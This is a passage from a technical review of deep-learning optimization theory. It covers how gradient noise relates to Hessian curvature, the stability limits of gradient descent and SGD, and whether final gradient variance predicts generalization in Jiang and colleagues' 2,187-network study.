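The Hessian and the gradient covariance also have different units. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 and the covariance by 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two can be proportional only if the constant of proportionality has the units of a loss, as $2L$ does in the squared-loss formula.

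Suppose a model has one weight $w$, and the loss of example $i$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w-c_i)^2$, a parabola whose curvature $h$ is the same for every example but whose centre $c_i$ varies. The gradients are $h(w-c_i)$, so their variance is $h^2V$, where $V$ is the variance of the centres. The mean loss at the minimum is $L=\tfrac{1}{2}hV$, so the gradient variance also equals $2Lh$. When the curvature rises from 1 to 4, the gradient variance rises fourfold if $L$ stays the same and sixteenfold if $V$ stays the same. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) builds a model on the second assumption, in which each minibatch loss is a randomly shifted copy of the full loss. The noise covariance is then proportional to the square of the Hessian.

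Zhang and colleagues derive a relation that does not depend on the form of the loss. They compare two similar training examples of the same class. Swapping one for the other slightly changes the input to a layer, and a small change to the layer's weights would have had the same effect on its output. The difference between the two example gradients is then roughly that change in the weights times the Hessian of the first example's loss. The covariance consists of squared gradient differences, so it follows the average of the squared per-example Hessians $h_i$, while the full Hessian is their plain average:

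$$\Sigma \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^2, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i$$

The average of the squared per-example curvatures is at least the square of the average curvature, and at most the average curvature times the largest curvature of any single example. The noise along any eigenvector of the Hessian therefore lies between a multiple of the squared curvature and a multiple of the curvature. If the noise follows a power law, noise ∝ curvature$^{\,q}$, the exponent $q$ should be between 1 and 2. The proof assumes that no per-example Hessian has negative eigenvalues.

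To test this, they trained small networks on 3, 6 or 10 classes of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, with four runs per setting. They compared noise and curvature along the 200 to 1,500 most curved directions within one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights. The table gives the range of the fitted exponents across the three class counts.

| Data and network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
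|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

The exponent is close to 1 for squared error, as the simple derivation predicts, and a few values fall slightly below the theoretical limit. For cross-entropy, it is above 1 in every setting.

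Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how curvature varies between examples. For both losses, a single large eigenvalue dominates each per-example Hessian. Replacing these eigenvalues with their average hardly changed the results for squared error, but it lowered the exponent for cross-entropy towards 1. Under cross-entropy, the examples with the largest curvature tend to be curved in the same directions as the full loss, and squaring gives them extra weight. It is still unknown why this happens only under cross-entropy.

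When gradient noise grows as curvature to a power above 1, the gradient variance gives the sharpest directions more weight than the Hessian's trace does. A minimum with a curvature of 1 in each of 100 directions and a minimum with a curvature of 100 in a single direction both have a trace of 100. If the noise grows as curvature to the power 1.5, with the same constant for both, the first has a gradient variance of 100 units and the second 1,000. Gradient variance would then be a measure somewhere between the trace and the largest eigenvalue, which fits the example with 100 training images.

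This evidence does not directly support comparisons between networks. The power law relates directions within one layer of one network, and comparing two networks also requires the law's constant factor, which can differ between them. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, the exponent fell from the input side to the output side, and several layers together need not follow a single power law. The exponent also changed with the batch size and the learning rate, both of which the 2019 study varied.

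Ahmed and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They assume that the gradient covariance is proportional to the Fisher matrix and test this on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, partway through training. Because the full matrices are too large, they compare only the diagonals. The cosine similarity between the diagonals was between 0.984 and 1.000 in every setting, where 1 means they are exactly proportional.

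A cosine this high can't rule out a superlinear relation between noise and curvature, because the few largest entries dominate the cosine. Suppose three directions have curvatures of 100, 10 and 1, and the noise grows as the curvature to the power 1.5, giving 1,000, about 32 and 1. The cosine between the two lists is 0.998, and with an exponent of 2 it is still 0.996. The timing also matters, because the training labels look least like draws from the model's predictions at the end of training, when the network fits nearly all of them.

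Their second test is harder to interpret. They report that the covariance equals the Fisher matrix times $\eta/B$, the learning rate divided by the batch size, with an error below 1% on MNIST for learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. But the gradient at given weights doesn't depend on the learning rate. For the factor to fit across this range, the ratio of the covariance to the Fisher matrix would have to grow a hundredfold. The match in size is therefore weak evidence that the covariance is proportional to the Fisher matrix.

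### The rescaling objection

Even if gradient variance tracked curvature perfectly, both would still depend on the weights, not only on the function the network computes. The earlier ReLU unit $f(x) = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$ computes the same function with weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ as with $(10, 0.1)$: it outputs $x$ for positive inputs and zero otherwise. For a positive input, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is $(w_2x, w_1x)$. At $x=1$ its squared length is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. The residuals are the same on every example, so the gradient variance and the Hessian's trace are both about 50 times larger for the second pair, although the generalization gap is the same.

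Dinh and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily sharp, as measured by either the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum is infinite whenever no layer's weights are all zero, so it cannot rank these minima by flatness.

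However, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that, in two-layer networks that interpolate the data, this kind of rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharper but not arbitrarily flatter. For the two-weight unit, the squared length of the output gradient at $x = 1$ is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. When the product of the weights is 1, the minimum of this sum is 2, reached when the weights are equal.

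Flatness would therefore be a fair basis for comparison if training always ended near the flattest version of a function. Weight decay pushes this unit toward its flattest version because it penalizes $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. But the 2019 study varied weight decay, so its networks may have ended at different distances from the flattest versions of their functions.

Other ways of writing a network set no limit on how flat the loss can become in some parameters. Weight normalization, for example, replaces a weight vector with $s\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, where the number $s$ sets the length and the vector $v$ sets only the direction. Stretching $v$ doesn't change the function, but it can make the loss arbitrarily flat with respect to $v$. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a claim about flatness means little unless it specifies how the network is parameterized.

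Before measuring each network, Jiang and colleagues put it into a standard form by folding batch normalization into the convolutions, but this leaves the relative scale of the layers arbitrary. Doubling the learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in one layer doubles the input to the next layer, and the next normalization cancels the change. After folding, the first layer's weights are twice as large and the second layer's half as large, which is the same rescaling as in the two-weight unit. Correcting for the scale of each layer isn't enough either, because single neurons can also be rescaled, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) points out.

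Another reply is to use a measure that doesn't change when layers or neurons are rescaled. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) constructs one by combining the curvature in one layer with the size of the weights there. In the two-weight unit, the squared first weight times the curvature along it is $1 \times 1$ for the weights $(1, 1)$ and $100 \times 0.01$ for $(10, 0.1)$, which is 1 in both cases. Gradient noise could be corrected the same way, by multiplying the variance of each weight's gradient by the square of the weight and adding up the results.

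Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, go further and allow any smooth change of parameters. Their measure is the mean squared example gradient, with lengths measured by the inverse of the Fisher matrix $F$, which makes it a ratio of noise to curvature:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i^{\top}F^{\dagger}g_i$$

$F^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $F$, which inverts $F$ only in the directions where it is not zero. A change of parameters alters $g_i$ and $F$ in ways that cancel.

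This much invariance can leave the measure dependent only on how well the network fits each example. In the two-class case, if no example's output gradient is a linear combination of the others, which is plausible when the weights far outnumber the examples, the measure reduces to the sum of $\varepsilon_i/(1-\varepsilon_i)$ over the training set. For the 100 examples above, this sum is 1.0 when the loss spreads evenly and 1.7 when it all falls on one example, whereas the gradient variance differs fortyfold. Computed exactly, the measure would therefore hardly distinguish networks that stopped at the same low loss, although the approximations to $F^{\dagger}$ that a large network requires could behave differently.

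Approximations can also lose the invariance. Ahmed and colleagues propose the trace of $F^{-1}H$, which is invariant in theory, and estimate it from the diagonals of the two matrices. On MNIST, the estimates were 388, 12,285 and 71,656 at batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512, while the ordinary Hessian traces were 0.8, 24.6 and 143.7. The ratio is about 500 at each batch size, so in these experiments the correction did little more than multiply the ordinary trace by a constant.

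Training is more likely to reach some weights than others that compute the same function. For example, the unit with weights $(10, 0.1)$ has a curvature of about 100 at $x = 1$, and gradient descent with a learning rate above 0.02 cannot settle at a minimum that sharp.

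## How does training at a large learning rate limit gradient noise?

At a large learning rate, SGD cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature is high or differs a lot between examples. Differences in curvature also make the gradients scatter around a solution that fits every example. Solutions that are stable at a large learning rate therefore have a smaller maximum gradient noise at a given loss. Jiang and colleagues wrote, "Stability with higher learning rates implies smaller noises in the minibatch gradient." They noted that advances such as batch normalization had made larger learning rates usable, which could explain why low gradient variance goes with good generalization. Their claim about stability holds for a quadratic loss, but their networks depart from that case in several ways.

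### The limit for gradient descent

Suppose a network has one weight, at distance $w$ from a minimum with curvature $h$, so that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ and the gradient is $hw$. A step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,w_t$$

The weight's distance from the minimum shrinks only if the factor $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $h < 2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature $h$ must be below 20. With a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands a little closer. With a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is about 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

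With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent can stay near a minimum only if the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$. This condition is called linear stability because it is derived by treating the gradient as a linear function of the weights, as it is for a quadratic loss.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, compared this limit with the solutions that full-batch gradient descent finds. They trained small networks with squared error on 1,000 images from FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) or CIFAR-10. They ran each setting five times, training until the loss was below 0.0001.

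| Learning rate | Limit $2/\eta$ | Largest eigenvalue, FashionMNIST | Largest eigenvalue, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Stability only rules out curvatures above the limit, but in most settings training ended with curvature almost exactly at the limit. Wu, Ma and E suggest that sharp minima may be much more common than flat ones, so gradient descent tends to end at the sharpest minimum where it is stable.

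### The stricter limit for SGD

SGD follows a different loss at each step, and each of these losses has its own curvature. Let example $i$ have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a_iw^2$, so that every example is fitted perfectly at $w=0$. With a batch size of 1, a step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a_i$ for a randomly chosen $i$. On average, the squared distance from the minimum is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-\eta a_i)^2 = (1-\eta\bar a)^2 + \eta^2 s^2$$

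where $\bar a$ is the mean of the curvatures and $s^2$ is their variance. The squared distance shrinks on average if this number is below 1, which requires $\eta < 2\bar a/(\bar a^2+s^2)$. If all the curvatures are the same, this is the limit for gradient descent. Any variation between examples lowers it.

A larger batch reduces the effect of the variation because the term $\eta^2s^2$ is multiplied by $\frac{N-B}{B(N-1)}$, which is about $1/B$ for a small batch. The same factor converts gradient variance per example into variance per minibatch. Both terms must be at most 1, so a stable minimum must have $\bar a \le 2/\eta$ and $s \le \sqrt{B}/\eta$, approximately. Wu, Ma and E call $s$ the non-uniformity and extend the condition to many weights by using the matrix variance of the Hessians of individual examples.

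Two training sets with two examples each show what the extra condition does. In the first, both examples have a curvature of 1. In the second, one has a curvature of 2 and the other is completely flat.

| Curvatures | Mean curvature | Highest stable $\eta$, gradient descent | Highest stable $\eta$, SGD with $B=1$ | Example gradients at $w$ | Gradient variance per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
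| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $w$ and $w$ | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $2w$ and $0$ | $w^2$ |

At a learning rate of 1.5, gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum at every step for both pairs. SGD does the same with the first pair. With the second pair, SGD doubles the distance when it draws the curved example and leaves it unchanged when it draws the flat one, so the squared distance grows by a factor of 2.5 per step on average.

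Both pairs have the same training loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, so no measure based on the Hessian can distinguish them, but gradient variance can if it is measured away from the minimum. At $w = 0.1$, both losses are 0.005, and the variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. At $w = 0$, the variance is 0 for both, which is a reason to measure it at a fixed loss above zero.

For any set of curvatures in this model, the gradient variance per example is $s^2w^2$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar aw^2$, so this equals $2Ls^2/\bar a$. Combining it with the stability condition for a batch size of $B$ gives

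$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma \;\le\; 2BL\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\bar a\right)$$

This is a precise form of the 2019 claim. At a given loss and batch size, doubling the learning rate more than halves the highest gradient variance that a stable solution can have. But this is only an upper limit, so a network trained at a small learning rate can also end up with little gradient noise. The first pair of examples, for instance, has no gradient variance at any learning rate.

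The same reasoning applies to models with many weights. Near a minimum that fits every example, each example's gradient is roughly that example's Hessian times the displacement from the minimum, an expansion that Zhang and colleagues also describe. The gradients vary across examples because the Hessians differ.

### Evidence that SGD avoids uneven minima

Wu, Ma and E built a loss with two minima, both with a mean curvature of 2. At the first minimum both examples have a curvature of 2, and at the second they have curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8. With a learning rate of 0.7, SGD started 0.00001 from the second minimum left it and settled at the first, while gradient descent stayed at the second.

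Their networks behaved similarly. On CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, the non-uniformity was about 350 after full-batch gradient descent and about 100 after SGD with batches of 4, for which the limit is 200. In another test, they used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 to fit FashionMNIST images, including 200 with random labels, and reached a solution with a non-uniformity of 51.7. When they continued from that solution with SGD at the same learning rate, the weights moved away with batches of 4, for which the limit is 20, but not with batches of 100, for which the limit is 100.

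Across the networks tested, non-uniformity was roughly proportional to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. The theory does not predict this proportionality, but this proportionality would explain why small batches also led to a lower largest eigenvalue, even though the stability condition restricts that eigenvalue equally at every batch size.

How much the batch size affects the highest stable learning rate depends on whether the examples curve the loss in the same directions. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) shows that minibatch SGD has the same stability limit as an algorithm that takes a single-example step with a probability of roughly $1/B$ and a full-batch step otherwise. If half the examples in a large training set have a curvature of 2 along a single weight and half have none, the highest stable learning rate is 1 for a batch size of 1, 1.6 for 4, 1.94 for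 32 and 2 for the full batch. A moderate batch is therefore nearly as stable as the full batch, and the paper suggests that this is typical.

The difference can be far larger when each example curves the loss in its own direction. Suppose the loss is squared error and the output gradients of the $N$ training examples are perpendicular, each with squared length $c$. The full loss then has curvature $c/N$ along each output gradient, while the loss of a minibatch has curvature $c/B$ along the output gradients of its $B$ examples. Gradient descent is therefore stable up to $c = 2N/\eta$ and SGD up to $c = 2B/\eta$. With 50,000 examples and a batch size of 32, the first limit is more than 1,500 times the second.

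These results measure stability by the average squared distance from the minimum, which a few runs that move very far away can dominate. For curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8, this average grows at learning rates above 0.552, but a typical run diverges only above 0.559. For curvatures of 2 and 0, the two limits are the same. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a definition closer to the typical-run one, based on whether SGD has a positive probability of converging near the minimum.

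### A limit on the whole Hessian

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, use the structure of the noise to limit the Hessian itself. They measure sharpness by the Frobenius norm $\lVert H\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which lies between the largest eigenvalue and the trace. They assume squared loss and a minimum that fits every example.

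Their argument considers only the part of the loss that comes from noise. After one step the expected loss is at least $\frac{\eta^2}{2B}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$. If the noise covariance were exactly $2LH$, the trace would be $2L\lVert H\rVert_F^2$. In general it is $\mu$ times that, where $\mu$ is the ratio that Wang and Wu later studied. The expected loss after one step is therefore at least $\eta^2\mu\lVert H\rVert_F^2/B$ times the current loss. At a stable minimum this multiple can't exceed 1, so

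$$\lVert H\rVert_F \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu}}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and $\mu=1$, the norm can be at most 80. Stability under full-batch gradient descent limits each eigenvalue separately, so at the same learning rate it only guarantees a norm below 20,000 for a network with a million weights.

If the norm is twice the limit, the loss grows at least fourfold per step. Wu, Wang and Su saw such fast escapes when they let gradient descent converge and then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, and SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. The escape is fast because the noise grows with the loss, so each move away from the minimum makes the next one larger. If the noise is bounded and the learning rate keeps gradient descent stable, the expected loss can grow at most linearly with the number of steps.

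They also trained standard image classifiers, VGG nets and ResNets, on all of CIFAR-10. The measured norms were below the limit, and close to it for some VGG nets. The limit was tighter for smaller batches, where noise contributes more to instability.

Under squared loss, gradient variance is closer to the trace than to the Frobenius norm, so a limit on the Frobenius norm does not directly limit the variance. When Wu, Wang and Su made small networks larger, the Frobenius norm hardly changed but the trace rose significantly. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that $\operatorname{tr}H \le 2/\eta$ at any global minimum that is linearly stable for SGD. Combined with the squared-loss relation $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma\approx 2L\operatorname{tr}G$, this limits the gradient variance per example to about $4L/\eta$. The one-weight model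 gives the same limit for a batch size of 1 when $\bar a$ is much smaller than $2/\eta$. The 2023 paper also concludes that stable minima generalize well in some kinds of model.

### The edge of stability

Stability theory describes where an optimizer can stay, but its limit affects the solution only if training approaches it. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that full-batch gradient descent does approach it. During training, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The training loss no longer falls at every step, but it keeps falling over long stretches.

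Training on a purely quadratic loss would diverge once the curvature passed $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) summarizes the explanation that Damian and colleagues gave in 2023 for why training a network doesn't. Above that limit, the weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grow. In a network the curvature varies with the weights, and the third derivatives of the loss turn large swings into a push towards lower curvature. Once the curvature is back below $2/\eta$, the swings die down and ordinary training raises the curvature again.

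The 2021 result is precise only for full-batch training. With SGD the largest eigenvalue levels off below $2/\eta$, and it does so at lower values for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that does settle at $2/\eta$. They call it Batch Sharpness:

$$\text{Batch Sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^{\top}\hat H\,\hat g\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat g\rVert^2\right]}$$

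Here $\hat g$ and $\hat H$ are the gradient and the Hessian of the same minibatch, and the averages run over all minibatches. The ratio is the curvature along SGD's steps. For the training set with curvatures 2 and 0 and a batch size of 1, only the curved example has a gradient, so Batch Sharpness is 2 even though the mean curvature is 1. It equals $2/\eta$ at a learning rate of 1, which is where SGD becomes unstable. For the curvatures 1 and 1, Batch Sharpness is 1, which gives the correct learning rate limit of 2.

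Andreyev and Beneventano trained three kinds of network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch Sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there at every batch size and learning rate they tried, while the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian settled lower. When they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training, the loss spiked, then Batch Sharpness settled at the new limit and the largest eigenvalue ended lower. The largest eigenvalue had been below both the old and the new value of $2/\eta$, so it could not have caused the spike.

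Two papers from 2026 address why small batches lower the largest eigenvalue. Liao and colleagues extend the account of the swings. Gradient noise keeps the weights swinging along the sharpest direction even when the curvature is below the limit, so the push towards lower curvature continues. Their formula for the level where the curvature settles is

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma^2}{4\alpha}$$

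where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the sharpest direction, $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary training raises the curvature, and $\beta$ is the strength of the push back. They tested it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which $2/\eta$ is 200. In a fully connected network, the largest eigenvalue settled at about 208 with full-batch training and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the values were 202 and 131.

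The shortfall should be proportional to $1/B$. In the fully connected network, it fell as $B^{-1.27}$, which is roughly consistent with the theory. Andreyev and Beneventano, however, found no power law across their architectures and learning rates. Liao and colleagues note that the absolute size of the predicted shortfall is sensitive to how one measures $\alpha$, so their evidence mainly supports the trend.

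Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive equations for the average and the covariance of the weights over many runs of SGD. Without noise, the spread between runs becomes unstable exactly at a curvature of $2/\eta$. Differences in curvature between batches lower this limit. The equations predicted the total spread to within 10% for a small classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, as long as the noise was low or moderate.

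The lower curvature could come from noise in the gradient or from differences in curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the examples, which preserves the differences in curvature, also kept the largest eigenvalue well below $2/\eta$, but adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not. This counts against explanations based on gradient noise alone, such as the formula of Liao and colleagues. The experiments by Liao and colleagues can't separate the two causes because they varied the batch size, which changes both.

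### Noise scale and gradient variance

The noise scale $\eta/B$, or temperature, is set before training, whereas final gradient variance is a property of the solution that training reaches. The noise in each step depends on both.

Keskar and colleagues credited the noise of small batches with leading SGD to flat minima that generalize well, whereas the 2019 measure treats gradient noise at the end of training as a bad sign. The two ideas are compatible, because a large noise scale makes it hard for SGD to stay at a minimum where the gradients of individual examples differ. Noisier training can therefore end with less gradient noise. With the two pairs of curvatures, SGD at a learning rate of 1.5 and a batch size of 1 leaves the minimum with curvatures 2 and 0 but can stay at the one with curvatures 1 and 1, where the gradients don't scatter at all. Gradient descent at the same learning rate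 can stay at either.

### Gradient variance at equilibrium

In the cases so far, the noise vanishes at the minimum. When a network can't fit every example, some noise remains, and SGD with a constant learning rate never comes to rest. The weights end up moving around the minimum at a roughly constant average distance. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish this wobble, which also happens in flat regions, from the swings that high curvature causes. If the learning rate is raised slightly, the wobble grows and then levels off, while the swings throw the weights out of the region.

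The size of the wobble determines the gradient variance at a given loss. Let $w^*$ be the minimum of a quadratic loss and $L_{\min}$ the loss there. One step of SGD changes the expected squared distance from the minimum by

$$-2\eta\,(w-w^*)^{\top}\nabla L + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$$

For a quadratic loss, $(w-w^*)^{\top}\nabla L$ equals $2(L-L_{\min})$. The average squared length of the minibatch gradient is its variance plus the squared length of the full gradient. The change is therefore

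$$-4\eta\,(L-L_{\min}) + \eta^2\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{B}+\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the pull towards the minimum, and the second is the spread that comes from taking steps of finite length. At equilibrium they cancel on average. The full gradient makes up at most a share $\eta\lambda_{\max}/2$ of the balance, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, so for a small learning rate it is negligible. This leaves

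$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{B}\approx\frac{4\,(L-L_{\min})}{\eta},\qquad \operatorname{tr}\Sigma\approx\frac{4B\,(L-L_{\min})}{\eta}$$

Schmid and Murray's equation for the covariance of the weights gives the same result when its terms balance. They credit Yaida with exact relations of this kind.

The formula no longer contains the curvature, so two networks at equilibrium with the same excess loss $L-L_{\min}$ and the same settings have the same gradient variance, even if one minimum is 100 times sharper than the other. If the settings differ, the variance per example at a given excess loss is proportional to $B/\eta$. The table gives the predicted values for the 2019 study's batch sizes and SGD learning rates at an excess loss of 0.01.

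| Learning rate | $B=32$ | $B=64$ | $B=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 25.6 | 51.2 |
| 0.032 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

Jiang and colleagues used momentum of 0.9, which adds 0.9 times the previous step to each new one. For small learning rates, this acts like a learning rate ten times larger. Accounting for it divides every value in the table by 10 and leaves their order unchanged.

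In their study, smaller batches and larger learning rates mostly went with smaller generalization gaps. If the networks were at equilibrium, gradient variance could therefore rank these nine settings well without containing any information about the solutions. The same ranking could be computed from $B/\eta$ before training.

The result depends on which variance one measures. The variance per minibatch, at each network's own batch size, is $4(L-L_{\min})/\eta$, so it would be the same for networks that differ only in batch size. The 2019 measure tended to rank such networks correctly, so it probably used a different variance.

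### When the equilibrium formula fails

A network with many more weights than training examples can often fit all of them. Both the loss and the noise are then zero at the minimum, so SGD no longer settles at a positive loss. It either converges to the minimum or moves away from it. While the steps bring the weights closer on average, the pull in the calculation above is stronger than the spread, and the formula becomes an inequality:

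$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{B}+\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 < \frac{4L}{\eta}$$

The variance can be well below the limit, as the two pairs of curvatures show. With $B=1$ and a learning rate of 0.5, the limit is $8L$, but the variance is $2L$ for the curvatures 2 and 0, and zero for 1 and 1. The settings determine the upper limit at a given loss, but two networks with the same settings and loss can have different gradient variances, so the measure can contain information that the settings do not.

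Stopping early has the same effect even if the minimum loss is above zero. A network whose loss was still falling when it reached the 2019 study's target had not reached equilibrium, so its gradient variance could be well below the formula's value. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the gap between the current loss and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every $1/(2\eta h)$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes 50 steps for a curvature of 1 and 50,000 steps for a curvature of 0.001, so the flat directions of a network may not reach equilibrium during training.

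Reducing the learning rate during training also causes a mismatch between the formula and the actual gradient variance. The 2019 study cut the rate tenfold after 60,000 steps and again after 90,000. The first cut came after about 38 epochs for batches of 32 and 153 epochs for batches of 128, so networks that reached the target loss before then trained at the initial rate throughout. Right after a cut, the weights are unchanged, and so is the gradient variance, but the formula with the new learning rate predicts a variance ten times as large. The prediction and the actual variance agree again only after the excess loss has fallen to a tenth of its value before the cut.

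The earlier learning rate can also have a lasting effect on the solution. When Andreyev and Beneventano reduced the learning rate partway through training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose again but settled at a lower level than in runs that used the smaller learning rate from the start. The final curvature therefore depends on both the initial and final learning rates, and the same is probably true of gradient variance.

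The assumption that $\eta$ is small fails at learning rates near the limit of stability. For one weight with constant noise, the true variance is lower than the formula's value by a fraction $\eta h/2$, which is 5% when $\eta h$ is 0.1 and 50% when it is 1. The error in the total can still be small if only a few directions of a large network are that sharp.

Cross-entropy is a more serious problem for applying any of this to the 2019 study. Wu, Ma and E used squared error because the Hessian of the cross-entropy vanishes as the loss approaches zero, which makes a quadratic approximation around the minimum useless. With two classes and the loss spread evenly across examples, the Gauss–Newton trace is about $L$ times the average squared length of the output gradients. If those lengths stay the same while the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the curvature falls tenfold. A network that was at the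 edge of stability earlier in training is then well below the stability limit by the end.

The learning rate could still affect the final gradient variance through its effect earlier in training. Suppose that the trace limit of $2B/\eta$, from the example with perpendicular output gradients, applied when the loss was 0.1. The average squared length of the output gradients was then at most about $20B/\eta$. If it didn't grow afterwards, the gradient variance at a loss of 0.01 is at most about $0.002B/\eta$, and this upper bound is still smaller for a larger learning rate. But the stability argument doesn't rule out the output gradients growing once the curvature has fallen.

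Only a third of the settings in the 2019 study used SGD with momentum. The rest used Adam or RMSProp, which divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Their learning rates are not comparable with SGD's, and any stability limit applies to the Hessian after the same rescaling. Andreyev and Beneventano did not test momentum or adaptive methods, so their results do not show how Batch Sharpness behaves in any of the networks that Jiang and colleagues based their proposal on.

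## Does final gradient variance predict generalization across hyperparameter settings?

In the 2019 study, networks with lower final gradient variance tended to generalize better, but the relationship was modest. In the main experiment, the measure ranked about two thirds of all pairs of networks correctly. It did worse in repeated runs and little better than chance on a second dataset. Few researchers have tested it directly since.

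### The networks

Jiang and colleagues wanted networks that all fit their training data but had widely different generalization gaps. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained one network for every combination, for a total of $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout probability | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1, 0.032, 0.01 for SGD; 0.001, 0.00032, 0.0001 for Adam and RMSProp |
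| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 (0.0003 for RMSProp) |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |

The design resembles Network-in-Network, in which two 1×1 convolutions follow each 3×3 convolution. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so each one's generalization gap was within one percentage point of its test error.

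They computed more than 40 complexity measures, including final gradient variance. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times, and ran it once on SVHN (street-view images of house numbers) and once on CIFAR-10 with a stopping loss of 0.1. In total they trained more than 10,000 networks.

### Scoring a measure

Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same networks, one by the measure and one by the generalization gap. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Then

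$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Consider three made-up networks that differ only in batch size.

| Batch size | Gradient variance | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 12 points |
| 64 | 14 | 13 points |
| 128 | 13 | 15 points |

The first network has both the lowest variance and the smallest gap, so variance puts it in the right order with each of the other two. Variance puts the remaining pair in the wrong order, because the network with a batch size of 64 has the higher variance but the smaller gap. With two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, τ is 1/3. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, or two thirds.

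The overall τ is computed over all pairs of networks, about 2.4 million, which differ on average in 4.7 of the seven hyperparameters. A measure can have a high overall τ just by tracking depth. On CIFAR-10, the deeper of two otherwise identical networks had the smaller generalization gap about 95% of the time, and two thirds of all pairs differ in depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have an overall τ of 0.362.

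They therefore proposed a more controlled score, Ψ. For each hyperparameter there are 729 groups of three networks that differ in nothing else, like the three in the example. They compute τ within each group and average over the groups, then average the seven results:

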